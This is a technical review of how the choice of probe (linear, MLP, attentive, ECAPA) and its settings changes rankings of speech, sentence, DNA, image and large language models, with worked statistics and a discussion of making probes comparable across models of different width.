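Zaiem and colleagues point out that on Buckeye, WavLM Large is the best model with ContextNet but only fourth with the LSTM. Both results come from transcribing without a language model, which would correct unlikely sequences of words. With one, WavLM Large is first with both probes, and the rank agreement for all nine models rises from 0.56 to 0.92. The language model is applied after the probe and changes neither the representations nor the trained probes. Much of the instability on Buckeye therefore seems to come from how well each probe spelled words, which a language model can correct.

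### More than capacity changed

Zaiem and colleagues describe their second set of probes as larger and recommend larger probes, but the transcription probes in that set all have fewer weights than the LSTMs they replace. For speaker verification, ECAPA has only about 30% more weights than the x-vector probe but almost halves the average error. Only the emotion and intent probes became far larger, and they also gained access to the order of events in the recording. A linear probe that first averages over time cannot distinguish a rising voice from a falling one, however many weights it has.

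The probes also read different layers. Along with each probe, training learns a weighting of all the network's layers:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i R_i, \qquad w = \mathrm{softmax}(p)$$

Here $R_i$ contains the activations of layer $i$, $N$ is the number of layers and $p$ is learned. On emotion, the linear probe relied on high layers, often a single one. The ECAPA probe spread its weight over many layers, but on Data2vec it mainly used the first two. The two probes therefore used different representations from the same network.

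Zaiem and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training each probe again with the layer weights fixed to the values that one of the two probes had learned:

| Probe | Layer weights from | Data2vec Base | Data2vec Large | WavLM Base | WavLM Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 63.0 | 64.0 | 67.8 | 75.3 | 67.5 |
| Linear | ECAPA | 63.0 | 63.9 | 67.9 | 75.3 | 67.5 |
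| ECAPA | Linear | 62.6 | 67.9 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 68.6 |
| ECAPA | ECAPA | 72.1 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

ECAPA gains only about one point over the linear probe when both use the linear probe's layers, and almost five more when it uses its own. With the linear probe's layers, ECAPA also ranks the four models in the same order as the linear probe does. Data2vec Base is 5.3 points behind Data2vec Large with those layers, but 0.8 points ahead with ECAPA's own. In this family, at least, the reversal depends on which layers the probe reads. The experiment leaves out HuBERT and Wav2vec 2.0, which had the largest reversals. The linear probe's results are also surprisingly similar across the two sets of layers, which are supposed to be very different, so that half of the experiment is worth repeating.

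Large probes are often criticised for overfitting their small labelled datasets, so Zaiem and colleagues tested trained probes on new datasets without further training. The larger probes still did better, so their advantage does not come only from quirks in the original recordings. For emotion, they raised average accuracy over three models from 46.4% to 49.4% on English recordings by actors and from 21.0% to 32.2% on recordings in other languages, where guessing among four emotions gives about 25%. For speaker verification, the larger probe, ECAPA, lowered the error from 19.3% to 17.3% on Chinese speech and from 40.7% to 34.5% on pairs that included singing.

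They also tried comparing the models without probes. In an ABX test, recordings A and X contain the same sounds and B contains different ones, and the network makes an error if its activations for X are closer to those for B than to those for A. They ran 10,000 such tests on Buckeye, and a similar test with pairs of recordings for speakers. Calculated from the published ranks, agreement with the second probes is 0.37 on Buckeye (the paper reports 0.48) and −0.02 for speakers. The speaker test agrees better with the x-vector probe, at 0.43. This fits Zaiem and colleagues' view that such tests amount to probing with very little capacity, because they detect only information that already separates the recordings by distance. The ranking might still change with the researcher's choice of distance measure.

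### Sentence encoders and four classifiers

An earlier study kept the input to the probe constant. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, compared seven ways of turning a sentence into one vector, from averaged word vectors and untrained LSTMs to BERT. They used nine English tasks, such as predicting a sentence's length, whether its subject is plural, or whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. They trained four kinds of classifier on six amounts of data, from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences:

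- logistic regression, which is a linear probe;
- an MLP with 50 to 200 hidden units;
- a random forest, in which many decision trees vote;
- Naive Bayes, which treats every number in the vector as independent evidence.

For a classifier $c$ and two training sizes $s$ and $t$, they measured stability as the average correlation over the nine tasks:

$$\mathrm{sim}_c(s,t) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \rho\big(c_i(s),\, c_i(t)\big)$$

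where $c_i(s)$ lists the seven encoders' scores on task $i$. They then compared classifiers with each other in the same way. The first two columns of numbers are Spearman correlations and the last two are Pearson correlations:

| Classifier | Across data sizes, average | Across data sizes, lowest | With logistic regression, average | With logistic regression, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.52 | – | – |
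| MLP | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Linear and MLP probes agreed most closely, even though the average includes pairs with very different amounts of data. Naive Bayes results were almost unrelated to those of either probe. This may be because naive Bayes assumes that the numbers in a vector are independent, when they are strongly correlated.

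To choose a setting for other languages, Eger and colleagues identified the ranking with the most support for each task across all 24 combinations of classifier and number of sentences. They then scored each combination by how closely it matched those rankings, up to a maximum of 9. Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences scored highest (7.6), followed by logistic regression with 20,000 (7.3) and a random forest with 100,000 (7.2). MLPs with 10,000 to 30,000 sentences scored about 7.

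Eger and colleagues found 2,000 and 100,000 sentences the least stable sizes, and 100,000 is the default in SentEval, a standard toolkit for these tasks. This is weaker evidence against the default than it looks, because stability here means resembling the other settings, and these two sizes are furthest from the others, at the ends of the range. If the study had included half a million and a million sentences, 100,000 would probably have looked more typical.

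Their averages also understate agreement. They set every correlation with a p-value above 0.2 to zero, and with only seven encoders this removes anything between about −0.55 and 0.55. A task with a correlation of 0.5 therefore counts as showing no agreement.

Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking the region of stability for a "region of truth", because most probes can miss the same things. When they applied their preferred setting to Turkish, Russian and Georgian, the encoders' scores on the different tasks mostly had zero or weakly positive correlations with the English scores. They conclude that the region of stability itself may not carry over from English.

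### Changing only the penalty

Even logistic regression leaves the researcher to choose how strongly to penalize large weights. Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *GENEB*, benchmarked 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 tasks with logistic regression on frozen activations. They report that the rankings were stable under nonlinear probes. They also varied only the strength of this penalty for 11 of the models, in five steps spanning a factor of 10,000.

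| Training data | Average rank agreement | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| One example per class | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Ten examples per class | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| All the data | 0.77 | 0.44 |

LucaOne's score varied from 0.415 to 0.614 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. Its best score was higher than any other model's best, and only two models had a lower worst score. GenomeOcean-500M's score varied by only 0.014. Differences in the size of the models' activations may again partly explain this.

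Ledneva and colleagues point out that the large disagreements come from extreme settings, and that with ten examples neighbouring settings agree at 0.9 or better. A researcher who tunes the penalty separately for each model on held-out data should avoid the largest of these disagreements.

Their explanation for the first row is less convincing. They take the near-perfect agreement as a sign that the quality of the representation dominates when data are scarce. But with two classes and one example of each, logistic regression always places its boundary halfway between the two examples, at right angles to the line that joins them. The penalty changes how confident the probe is but not which side of the boundary a new example falls on, so the rankings had almost no chance to differ.

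### Linear and MLP probes on images

The choice of probe can affect how researchers train image models. In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) studied networks that learn without labels by giving altered copies of a photograph, such as a cropped or recoloured version, the same representation. They asked which representation would be ideal if a probe had to handle every possible way of grouping the photographs.

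The number of dimensions a representation needs depends on the probe. Suppose a network has to distinguish cats, dogs, oranges and lemons, and places them at the four corners of a square. A linear probe can separate any one of them from the rest, but it can't separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, which is the exclusive-or problem. In three dimensions, the four points can be arranged so that a linear probe can make every grouping. Dubois and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of dimensions a linear probe needs is at least the number of categories minus one. More flexible probes need fewer, and in their experiments adding dimensions helped MLP probes less than linear ones.

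They also conclude that a network should train with the same kind of classifier on top that researchers will later use as the probe. They tested this on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, with their own training method, DISSL:

| Network trained for | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Linear | 45.9% |
| Linear probes | MLP | 46.4% |
| MLP probes | MLP | 47.5% |

Training a network for the probe used to evaluate it raised scores by about one point, more than switching from a linear to an MLP probe on a network trained for linear ones. These differences are small, but runs varied by at most 0.2 points. This was not a ranking study, and its one comparison with an outside method shows no reversal. DISSL led DINO, an earlier method, by about two points with linear probes and, when trained for linear probes, by 1.7 with MLPs. The results do suggest that networks have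 an advantage on a benchmark when their developers trained them with its probe in mind.

### Attentive probes

Many recent image models divide a picture into patches and produce one vector for each patch, often with an extra vector that summarises the whole picture. A standard linear probe reads only the summary vector or the average of the patch vectors. This suits models trained by comparing whole pictures, such as DINO. It is less suitable for masked-image models, which are trained to fill in hidden patches, because that training does not particularly encourage them to gather information about the whole picture in one vector.

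An attentive probe learns which patches to read. In the version from *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), the probe has $M$ learned query vectors $u_j$. If the columns of $X$ are the patch vectors, each query computes

$$a_j = \mathrm{softmax}(X^\top u_j), \qquad y_j = W_j X a_j$$

The first step scores every patch against the query and turns the scores into weights. The second takes the weighted average of the patches and applies a learned matrix $W_j$ to give $y_j$. A linear classifier then takes all the $y_j$ together as input. The probe is nonlinear because the weights depend on the image.

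The study compared 19 pretrained models on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | How it learned | Linear | Attentive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIM, base | Masked images | 51.5 | 65.1 | 13.6 |
| MAE, base | Masked images | 67.7 | 75.6 | 7.9 |
| CAPI, large | Masked images | 81.5 | 83.6 | 2.1 |
| BYOL | Whole pictures | 74.3 | 75.1 | 0.8 |
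| DINO, base | Whole pictures | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 |
| CLIP, large | Pictures with captions | 82.3 | 83.4 | 1.1 |
| DiT | Generating images | 32.7 | 57.0 | 24.3 |

MAE overtakes BYOL and CAPI overtakes CLIP, which the study presents as a challenge to the view that masked-image models are weaker. Both leads are at most half a point. The Spearman correlation between the linear and attentive results over all 19 models is 0.98, far higher than in most of the speech tasks. The wide range of scores raises the correlation, as it did on LibriSpeech, because a change of probe will not reverse the order of a model at 33% and one at 87%.

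Some of the reversals are also between models that differ in architecture and size. BYOL is a convolutional network with 26 million weights, while MAE's base version is a transformer with 87 million. Five of the 19 models share the same transformer design, size and pretraining images, and both probes rank them in the same order, from best to worst: BEiTv2, iBOT, DINO, MAE and SimMIM. But the gap between DINO and MAE shrinks from 9.6 points to 2.2 when the probe changes. Rank agreement does not measure the size of the gap, which would matter more than the order to someone deciding whether masked-image training is worth pursuing.

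The improvement does not depend on a larger probe. One reduced attentive probe on MAE has just over 200,000 weights, about a quarter as many as the linear probe, and still scores 70.3% against 67.7%. Unlike the linear probe, it has access to the separate patches, much as ECAPA had access to other layers and to the order of the sounds.

Researchers now often report both linear and attentive results. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) reports both for the same reason, that an attentive probe can use information spread across patches. Its linear probe uses the average of the patches, whereas the linear scores above mostly come from the summary vector. On ImageNet, a linear probe of MAE's base version scores 66.7% with the average and 67.7% with the summary vector, so two linear results for one model can differ by a point because the probes use different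 parts of its output.

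## Linear and nonlinear probes on large language models

Several 2026 studies of large language models and related systems trained linear probes to detect speaking style, truthfulness, hallucinated answers or spatial relations, then repeated part of the work with an MLP. The two probes usually scored within a few points of each other. Such a small difference suggests that the network encodes the property linearly but does not prove it, although researchers tend to treat it as proof. In a few cases, the choice of probe changed the ranking of models or layers.

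### Speaking style and medical truthfulness

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for speaking style in four models that process speech. Their recordings come from Expresso, a dataset in which speakers say the same sentences in different styles, such as happy, sad, laughing and whispering. The probes chose among seven styles, so chance accuracy is about 14%. The researchers averaged each layer's vectors over time, trained each probe on three speakers and tested it on a fourth.

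They added an MLP with 256 hidden units at 19 layers, mostly near the boundaries between a model's parts, where a network might convert information into a form that a linear probe cannot read. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model and layer | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, best encoder layer | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| Chroma, best encoder layer | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| Whisper, best encoder layer | 83.5 | 82.2 |
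| Qwen2-Audio, best encoder layer | 82.0 | 80.2 |
| Chroma, entry to the language backbone | 57.2 | 55.7 |
| Chroma, twelve layers later | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| Chroma, first decoder layer | 66.0 | 61.9 |

Replacing the linear probe with the MLP changed accuracy by −4.1 to +0.4 points across the 19 layers, with an average change of −1.0. Chroma overtook Qwen2.5-Omni as the best model, but the two had been only 0.03 points apart with the linear probe. Within each model, the order of the layers stayed the same, except that two Qwen2-Audio layers about 0.2 points apart swapped places.

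The MLP does help to interpret Chroma's 28-point drop in accuracy between the audio encoder and the language backbone. The drop could have occurred only because the style information changed into a form that the linear probe couldn't recover. But accuracy drops by 29 points with the MLP, so at least this MLP couldn't recover it either. The study's main finding also holds with either probe. When Koduru and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to describe the speaker's tone, it named the right style for only 19.7% of recordings, although both probes could recover the style from its encoder at least 80% of the time.

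Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found a small gain instead of a small loss. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions once with its right answer and once with a wrong one, and used a language model to rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical notes and casual internet language. They then gave each pair to four language models with 2 to 8 billion weights, along with a question about whether the answer was correct. They trained probes to separate right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. The training data was 400 of the questions in textbook style, and the test data was the other 100 in all four styles.

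An MLP with 128 hidden units raised the AUROC by an average of 0.037 over the 16 combinations of model and style. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that the MLP extracts "no meaningful additional signal".

Overlapping intervals are poor evidence for this, and according to the study's own methods section, overlap does not show that two conditions are equal. With 100 test questions, the linear probe's intervals are about 0.12 wide, so the two probes' intervals would usually overlap even if a gain of 0.037 were real. A confidence interval for the difference between the probes would test the claim directly, and it would probably be narrower because both probes were tested on the same questions. A gain of 0.037 is not negligible compared with other differences in the study. It exceeds the 0.031 that the linear probe loses on medical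 specialties missing from its training data, and it is close to that probe's lead of 0.04 to 0.05 over asking the two smallest models whether an answer is correct.

### From last place to first

The clearest change in a ranking of models appears in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026), which tests whether probes can detect hallucinations when users mix Hindi and English. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,190 questions in English, 2,242 in Hindi and 2,242 in "Hinglish", which Singh made by replacing some Hindi content words with English ones. An answer counted as faithful if it shared enough words with the reference answer, and as a hallucination otherwise.

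Singh trained a linear probe and an MLP with 64 hidden units at two positions, the last word of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, and the last word of the answer. The scores are AUROCs:

| Model and language | Faithful answers | Linear, before | MLP, before | Linear, after | MLP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 86.4% | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.811 | 0.818 |
| Mistral, English | 60.9% | 0.755 | 0.785 | 0.894 | 0.903 |
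| Qwen, English | 81.5% | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.837 | 0.850 |
| Llama, Hindi | 24.2% | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Mistral, Hindi | under 1% | 0.947 | 0.890 | 0.990 | 0.982 |
| Qwen, Hindi | 3.3% | 0.968 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Llama, Hinglish | 24.4% | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Mistral, Hinglish | under 1% | 0.893 | 0.699 | 0.977 | 0.966 |
| Qwen, Hinglish | 5.9% | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.981 | 0.977 |

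When probed on English questions before the answer, Mistral ranks last of the three models with the linear probe and first with the MLP. Singh gives no confidence intervals, but Hanley and McNeil's standard formula gives a standard error of roughly 0.015 to 0.02 for each AUROC. The best and worst models differ by 0.016 with the linear probe and 0.015 with the MLP, so neither ranking is reliable and the reversal means very little.

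In English, the models are further apart after the answer, and Mistral ranks first, Qwen second and Llama third with both probes. The only other change in the order is after Hindi answers, where Llama overtakes Qwen.

Mistral's gain of 0.030 on English questions could still be real. The two probes were compared on the same answers, which makes the comparison more precise than one between models. Mistral also had the most even mix of faithful and hallucinated English answers, which gave the MLP more examples of the rarer label to learn from. But this gain is the largest among 18 comparisons, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to overstate the true difference.

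### A larger probe with too few examples

Whether the MLP helps or hurts in Singh's experiment depends on how common the rarer label is. The MLP scores higher in all ten comparisons where at least 13% of the answers have the rarer label, and lower in all eight where fewer than 6% do.

The most extreme case is Mistral probed before its Hinglish answers, where the score fell from 0.893 to 0.699. Mistral gave at most 22 faithful answers to the 2,242 Hinglish questions. Singh used three-fold cross-validation, so each probe was trained on two thirds of the data, with at most about 15 faithful answers. The linear probe (about 4,100 weights) and the MLP (more than 262,000) can both fit their training labels perfectly, but the MLP can do so in many more ways, and with so few faithful answers, most of those ways will probably fail on new questions. Singh attributes the fall to this kind of overfitting.

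The fall may be partly due to an inflated linear score. Singh chose the layer where the linear probe did best and then trained the MLP at that layer. With 33 layers to choose from and only a handful of faithful answers, the best linear score was probably partly luck. Singh also describes giving extra weight to the rarer label only for the linear probe, so the MLP may have learned less from the faithful answers.

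A shortage of examples does not always lower the score this much. With the same small number of faithful answers, Mistral's Hinglish score after the answer falls only from 0.977 to 0.966. At that point, the difference between faithful and hallucinated answers is evidently clear enough for both probes to detect.

### Giving the baseline the same probe

An MLP can also change how a network compares with a simple baseline. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, studied CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and asked how well its text encoder represents spatial relations. Their captions consist of up to five short sentences, such as "A cup is on a table." They trained a probe to name one relation from a vector that summarises the whole caption. They then changed that relation, for example from "on" to "beneath", and tested whether the probe named the new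 one:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy on the new relation} - \tfrac{1}{16}$$

Subtracting 1/16 for the 16 relations and 1/12 for the 12 colours removes chance performance. The baseline was a bag of words, a vector that only counts how often each word occurs in the caption. The relation data had 1,196 training captions and 242 test captions, and the colour data had 1,918 and 482. The MLP had two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units.

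| Representation | Relations, linear | Relations, MLP | Colours, linear | Colours, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 | 0.039 | 0.099 |
| CLIP, layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.056 | 0.120 |
| CLIP, layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| CLIP, layer 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.292 | 0.319 |
| Bag of words | 0.359 | 0.218 | 0.359 | 0.259 |

The ranking of CLIP's layers depends heavily on the probe. Among the eight layers that Garg and Shani report for both probes, layer 2 ranks seventh for spatial relations with the linear probe and first with the MLP. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.48. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the jump at layer 2, because the 95% confidence interval for the last layer's linear score extends only about 0.04 to either side. At the last layer, by contrast, the MLP gains 0.02, or about five of the 242 captions.

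Someone who looked only at CLIP might conclude that its second layer has a rich nonlinear encoding of spatial relations. The same MLP scores almost exactly as well on a bag of words, however, so the result doesn't require anything beyond knowing which words are in the caption. (The MLP does not find more than the linear probe in the bag of words itself. It finds much less, perhaps because the linear probe can simply attach a weight to each relation word, while the MLP has to learn its hidden layers from about a thousand captions.)

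The comparison gives a different result if only one side changes its probe. CLIP's second layer reaches 13% of the bag-of-words score when both use linear probes, 98% when both use MLPs, and 60% when CLIP uses an MLP and the bag of words keeps the linear probe. For colours, CLIP's last layer scores below the bag of words when both use linear probes and above it when both use MLPs.

Garg and Shani emphasise that CLIP never reaches the bag of words' linear score for spatial relations, whichever probe they use on it. This fairly compares the best score found for each representation and supports their claim that CLIP's summary vector makes relations hard to recover. To find out which representation is easier for a particular probe family to read, we have to use that family on both. Their conclusion about spatial relations at the last layer holds either way, since 0.086 is well below both 0.218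 and 0.359.

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) trained linear probes on vision-language models to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images, then retrained the probes with a blank picture in place of every image. Across two models and two datasets, accuracy fell by between 6.9 and 16.4 points but stayed between 67% and 69%, so much of the original score did not depend on the image. An MLP might learn more than a linear probe from the wording of the questions, so a gain from an MLP would be hard to interpret without repeating the blank-image test with it.

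### What a null result supports

When an MLP does no better than a linear probe, the result applies only to that MLP, that vector and that amount of data. The vector may still contain more information about the property than either probe recovered, and the network may still encode the property nonlinearly.

Koduru and colleagues go further than this. They conclude that their linear probes are close to the ceiling of what any probe could decode, linear or nonlinear. But an MLP can reproduce any linear score with two hidden units, because

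$$w^\top h = \max(0,\, w^\top h) - \max(0,\, -w^\top h)$$

An MLP needs only 14 hidden units to reproduce a linear probe for seven styles, and this one had 256, so the best possible MLP of this size would do at least as well as the best linear probe. The trained MLP did worse at 15 of the 19 layers, by as much as 4.1 points, so it had failed to learn patterns that the linear probe found. This makes it a weak test for whether the layers contain other information.

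Chroma provides more direct evidence that an MLP probe can score low on information the network still has. At the entry to its language backbone, both probes read the speaking style with an accuracy of 56% or 57%, but twelve layers later they reach 79% or 80%. Koduru and colleagues suggest that the backbone reconstructs the style from context. Since the dataset contains the same sentences in different styles, the words alone are unlikely to reveal the style, so the backbone must have received the information in some other way. It may have been in the order of the vectors, which is lost when they are averaged over time, or at positions outside the audio. It may also have been in the averaged vector, in a form that neither probe could read.

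In CLIP, the choice of vector mattered far more than the choice of probe. At the last layer, switching from a linear probe to an MLP raised the score for spatial relations from 0.066 to 0.086. Reading the vector at the relation word instead of the summary vector raised the linear probe's score to 0.933, out of a maximum of 0.938. Garg and Shani point out that this shows only that the word can be identified at its own position, not that CLIP represents how the objects are arranged. To test for that, they swapped the two objects in each caption, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat", which a bag-of-words representation cannot tell apart. A linear probe on the summary vector separated original captions from swapped ones with 57% accuracy, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

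The design of these comparisons also tends to favour the linear probe. Both Singh and Mishra et al. chose layers by the linear probe's score and then trained the MLP on those layers, although it might have done better on others. Mishra et al. also held back a tenth of the MLP's training data to decide when to stop training, and Garg and Shani held back a fifth. Neither choice is unreasonable, but both make a real advantage for the MLP more likely to go unnoticed.

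Small test sets make it easy to miss a gain of one or two points from an MLP. In MedProb, the linear probe beat prompting by 5.1 points for one model on a test set of 263 questions, and even that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098).

A null result is more convincing when the researcher can show that the MLP would have found a nonlinear pattern. One way is to add an artificial pattern of known strength to the same vectors and check that the MLP learns it from the same number of examples. A null result is also more convincing when the linear score is close to perfect, because a nonlinear probe then has almost nothing to add. Singh's linear probe reaches 0.990 for Mistral after Hindi answers, though this score is uncertain because there are only 17 faithful answers. The linear probes for medical truthfulness average 0.775 in textbook style. Some of the remaining errors may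 come from models that don't know the answer, and some from information that a linear probe can't read, but the MLP comparison is too weak to tell how many come from each.

### Probes as detectors

Many of these probes are meant to flag a wrong answer before someone relies on it. Like the detectors for sleeper agents, they only have to work on the inputs they will receive. If an MLP detects more hallucinations than a linear probe on new data, it is the better detector, regardless of its selectivity.

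Singh describes prompt embedding probes, a detection method by Mrykhin and Malykh that adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input before a probe reads its activations. The method outperforms an ordinary linear probe. Because the added vectors change the activations, the probe's score is weak evidence about the model's normal representations, but the method can still be used as a detector.

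More complex probes often do little or no better than linear ones. According to Singh, Aiersilan found in 2026 that MLPs rarely improved hallucination detection by more than 0.01 AUROC in three language models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Singh's own results also favour linear probes when one label is rare, as is often the case when detecting unusual events.

A probe's performance depends more on whether it is tested on familiar kinds of input than on whether it is linear. When Mishra and colleagues moved their linear probe to other sets of medical exam questions, its AUROC fell by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on another, several times the 0.037 that the MLP had gained. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found a similar drop with medical images. For the smallest model they tested across datasets, a probe trained on radiology questions scored 83% on new questions from the same dataset, while a probe trained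 on pathology questions scored 57% on those radiology questions.

More varied training data can help. Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe on an equal mix of the four writing styles, with the same number of medical questions as before. Its AUROC rose by an average of 0.061 on the three styles other than textbook prose and fell by at most 0.03 on textbook prose.

An even simpler probe also did well on unfamiliar writing. It uses the direction between the average vector for right answers and the average vector for wrong ones:

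$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

On clinical notes, the style that was hardest for the ordinary linear probe, this difference-of-means probe scored an average of 0.070 higher. Mishra and colleagues blame the ordinary probe's penalty on large weights, which they think ties it too closely to textbook prose. The mathematics suggests the opposite. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and a very strong penalty $\lambda$, the ordinary probe gives every example a probability close to one half, and its weights become approximately

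$$w \approx \frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big(\sum_{\text{right}} h_i - \sum_{\text{wrong}} h_i\Big)$$

This is the difference-of-means direction, apart from its length. A stronger penalty would therefore make the two probes more alike, so the ordinary probe's penalty was more likely too weak than too strong.

A detector also needs a threshold, and AUROC does not depend on one. The linear probe's raw scores were poor estimates of the chance that an answer was right, with an average error of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling them on separate data (Platt scaling) reduced the error to 0.135. For one language model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style, so a threshold chosen on textbook questions could fail badly on clinical notes even if the probe still ranked most answers correctly.

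A high AUROC does not guarantee that a detector is useful. Singh's linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.977 for Mistral after Hinglish answers, but a rule that flags every answer would be right more than 99% of the time.

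## Making probes of different models comparable

Two models can be compared by training the same kind of probe on both, with the same settings and labelled examples, but the probes will differ in what they can fit if the models differ in width. For example, if one model has 768 activations per layer and the other has 4,096, a linear probe on the wider model has more than five times as many weights and can fit labellings that a probe on the narrower model cannot.

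### Counting labellings

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a linear classifier can fit. Suppose there are $N$ examples, each labelled "yes" or "no", so that there are $2^N$ possible labellings. The probe has $n$ weights, counting its constant as one of them. If the examples are in general position, meaning that no set of $n$ or fewer of their vectors is linearly dependent, the number of labellings it can fit is

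$$C(N,n) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces the argument, which adds one example at a time. Every labelling that the probe could fit before extends to the new example in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some boundary that fits the old labels can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point leaves one fewer free weight, so $C(N,n-1)$ labellings extend in both ways, and therefore $C(N+1,n) = C(N,n) + C(N,n-1)$.

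A linear probe on the four corners of a square has two weights and a constant, so by the formula it can produce $2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings. It cannot produce XOR or its negation.

With 4,000 examples, width makes an enormous difference:

| Activations | Share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 768 | about 1 in $10^{356}$ |
| 2,048 | 94% |
| 4,096 | 100% |

The share is 100% when there are at least as many weights as examples, and it falls to one half when there are twice as many examples as weights. It reaches one half at 1,538 examples for a probe on 768 activations and at 8,194 examples for a probe on 4,096 activations.

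Real activations may not be in general position, for example when a word has the same vector in every sentence. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that the count is then lower than Cover's. Width is therefore only a rough guide to a probe's capacity. Pimentel and colleagues' label shuffling is a useful check because it uses the actual vectors.

Cover's count concerns fitting the training set and does not directly measure test accuracy. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a probe on 1,024 activations that was trained on shuffled labels scored 48.75% on held-out examples, about the same as guessing. The count matters because a probe that can fit any labels can usually fit them in many ways, and the penalty and training procedure determine which one it finds. These choices tend to matter more for the wider model.

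### What a smaller network leaves out

Width also affects what the network stores. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained LSTMs of 10 to 600 units to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter, "a" or "b". They then trained probes to detect whether a string contained "c". In one version of the data, they had inserted "c" into half the strings at random, so it was useless for the main task.

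Accuracy on the main task was about the same at every network size, but probing accuracy fell as the networks got smaller. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that smaller networks have less room for information they don't need. A larger model may therefore get a higher probe score without being better at the task it was trained for.

They also tried MLP probes with one or two layers of 10 to 1,000 units, and found that larger probes did not reliably score higher. This makes it less likely that the smaller networks scored lower only because their probes had fewer weights, but doesn't rule it out, because adding hidden units to a probe is not the same as giving it more activations to read.

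### Rescaling and the penalty

Some differences between models shouldn't affect a comparison at all. Suppose we multiply every representation $h$ by an invertible matrix $A$. A linear probe with weights $WA^{-1}$ then gives exactly the scores that $W$ gave before:

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh$$

Every prediction that was available before is still available, so the lowest loss that a linear probe can reach without a penalty is unchanged. (If many sets of weights fit the training labels perfectly, as in the case of 4,000 examples and 4,096 activations, the training procedure may still pick a different one.)

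Weight decay removes most of this invariance, because it adds $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ to the loss, and $WA^{-1}$ generally has a different size from $W$. Only rotations and reflections are harmless for every probe, since they leave the size of the weights alone. If we halve the activations, the probe needs weights twice as large to make the same predictions, and

$$\lambda \lVert 2W \rVert^2 = 4\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

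So halving the activations has the same effect as quadrupling the penalty.

For example, suppose each of 100 examples has a single activation of 1 or −1 and a label equal to it. A least-squares fit with $\lambda = 100$ gives a weight of $100/(100+100) = 0.5$, so the predictions are 0.5 and −0.5. Halving the activations changes the weight to $50/(25+100) = 0.4$ and shrinks the predictions to 0.2 and −0.2. Keeping the original activations and raising $\lambda$ to 400 gives the same predictions, since $100/(100+400) = 0.2$. A penalty that suits one model may therefore be much too strong for a model with smaller activations, even if both represent the property equally well.

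Many researchers standardise the activations first, subtracting the mean of each one and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes differences in scale but not the effect of width. If a representation contains $k$ copies of the same activation, the probe can spread a weight $w$ over them, and the penalty falls from $\lambda w^2$ to

$$k\,\lambda\left(\frac{w}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda w^2}{k}$$

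If two models spread a property equally evenly over their activations, the same $\lambda$ is about 5.3 times weaker on 4,096 activations than on 768.

Standardising also makes the result depend on which coordinates the model uses, so rotating the representation can change the result. Whitening rotates the representation into uncorrelated directions and then gives each the same variance, which makes the result invariant again to every invertible linear map. However, it also amplifies directions that contain little but noise, and it needs more examples than activations to work properly.

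### One recipe for every model

The simplest way to make probes comparable is to keep everything the researcher controls the same for every model, including the probe family, the penalty, the training data and the number of steps. This prevents researchers from tuning the probe more carefully for a model they favour, and it makes the result easy to reproduce. The models' representations still differ in width and scale, so the same settings may suit one model better than another.

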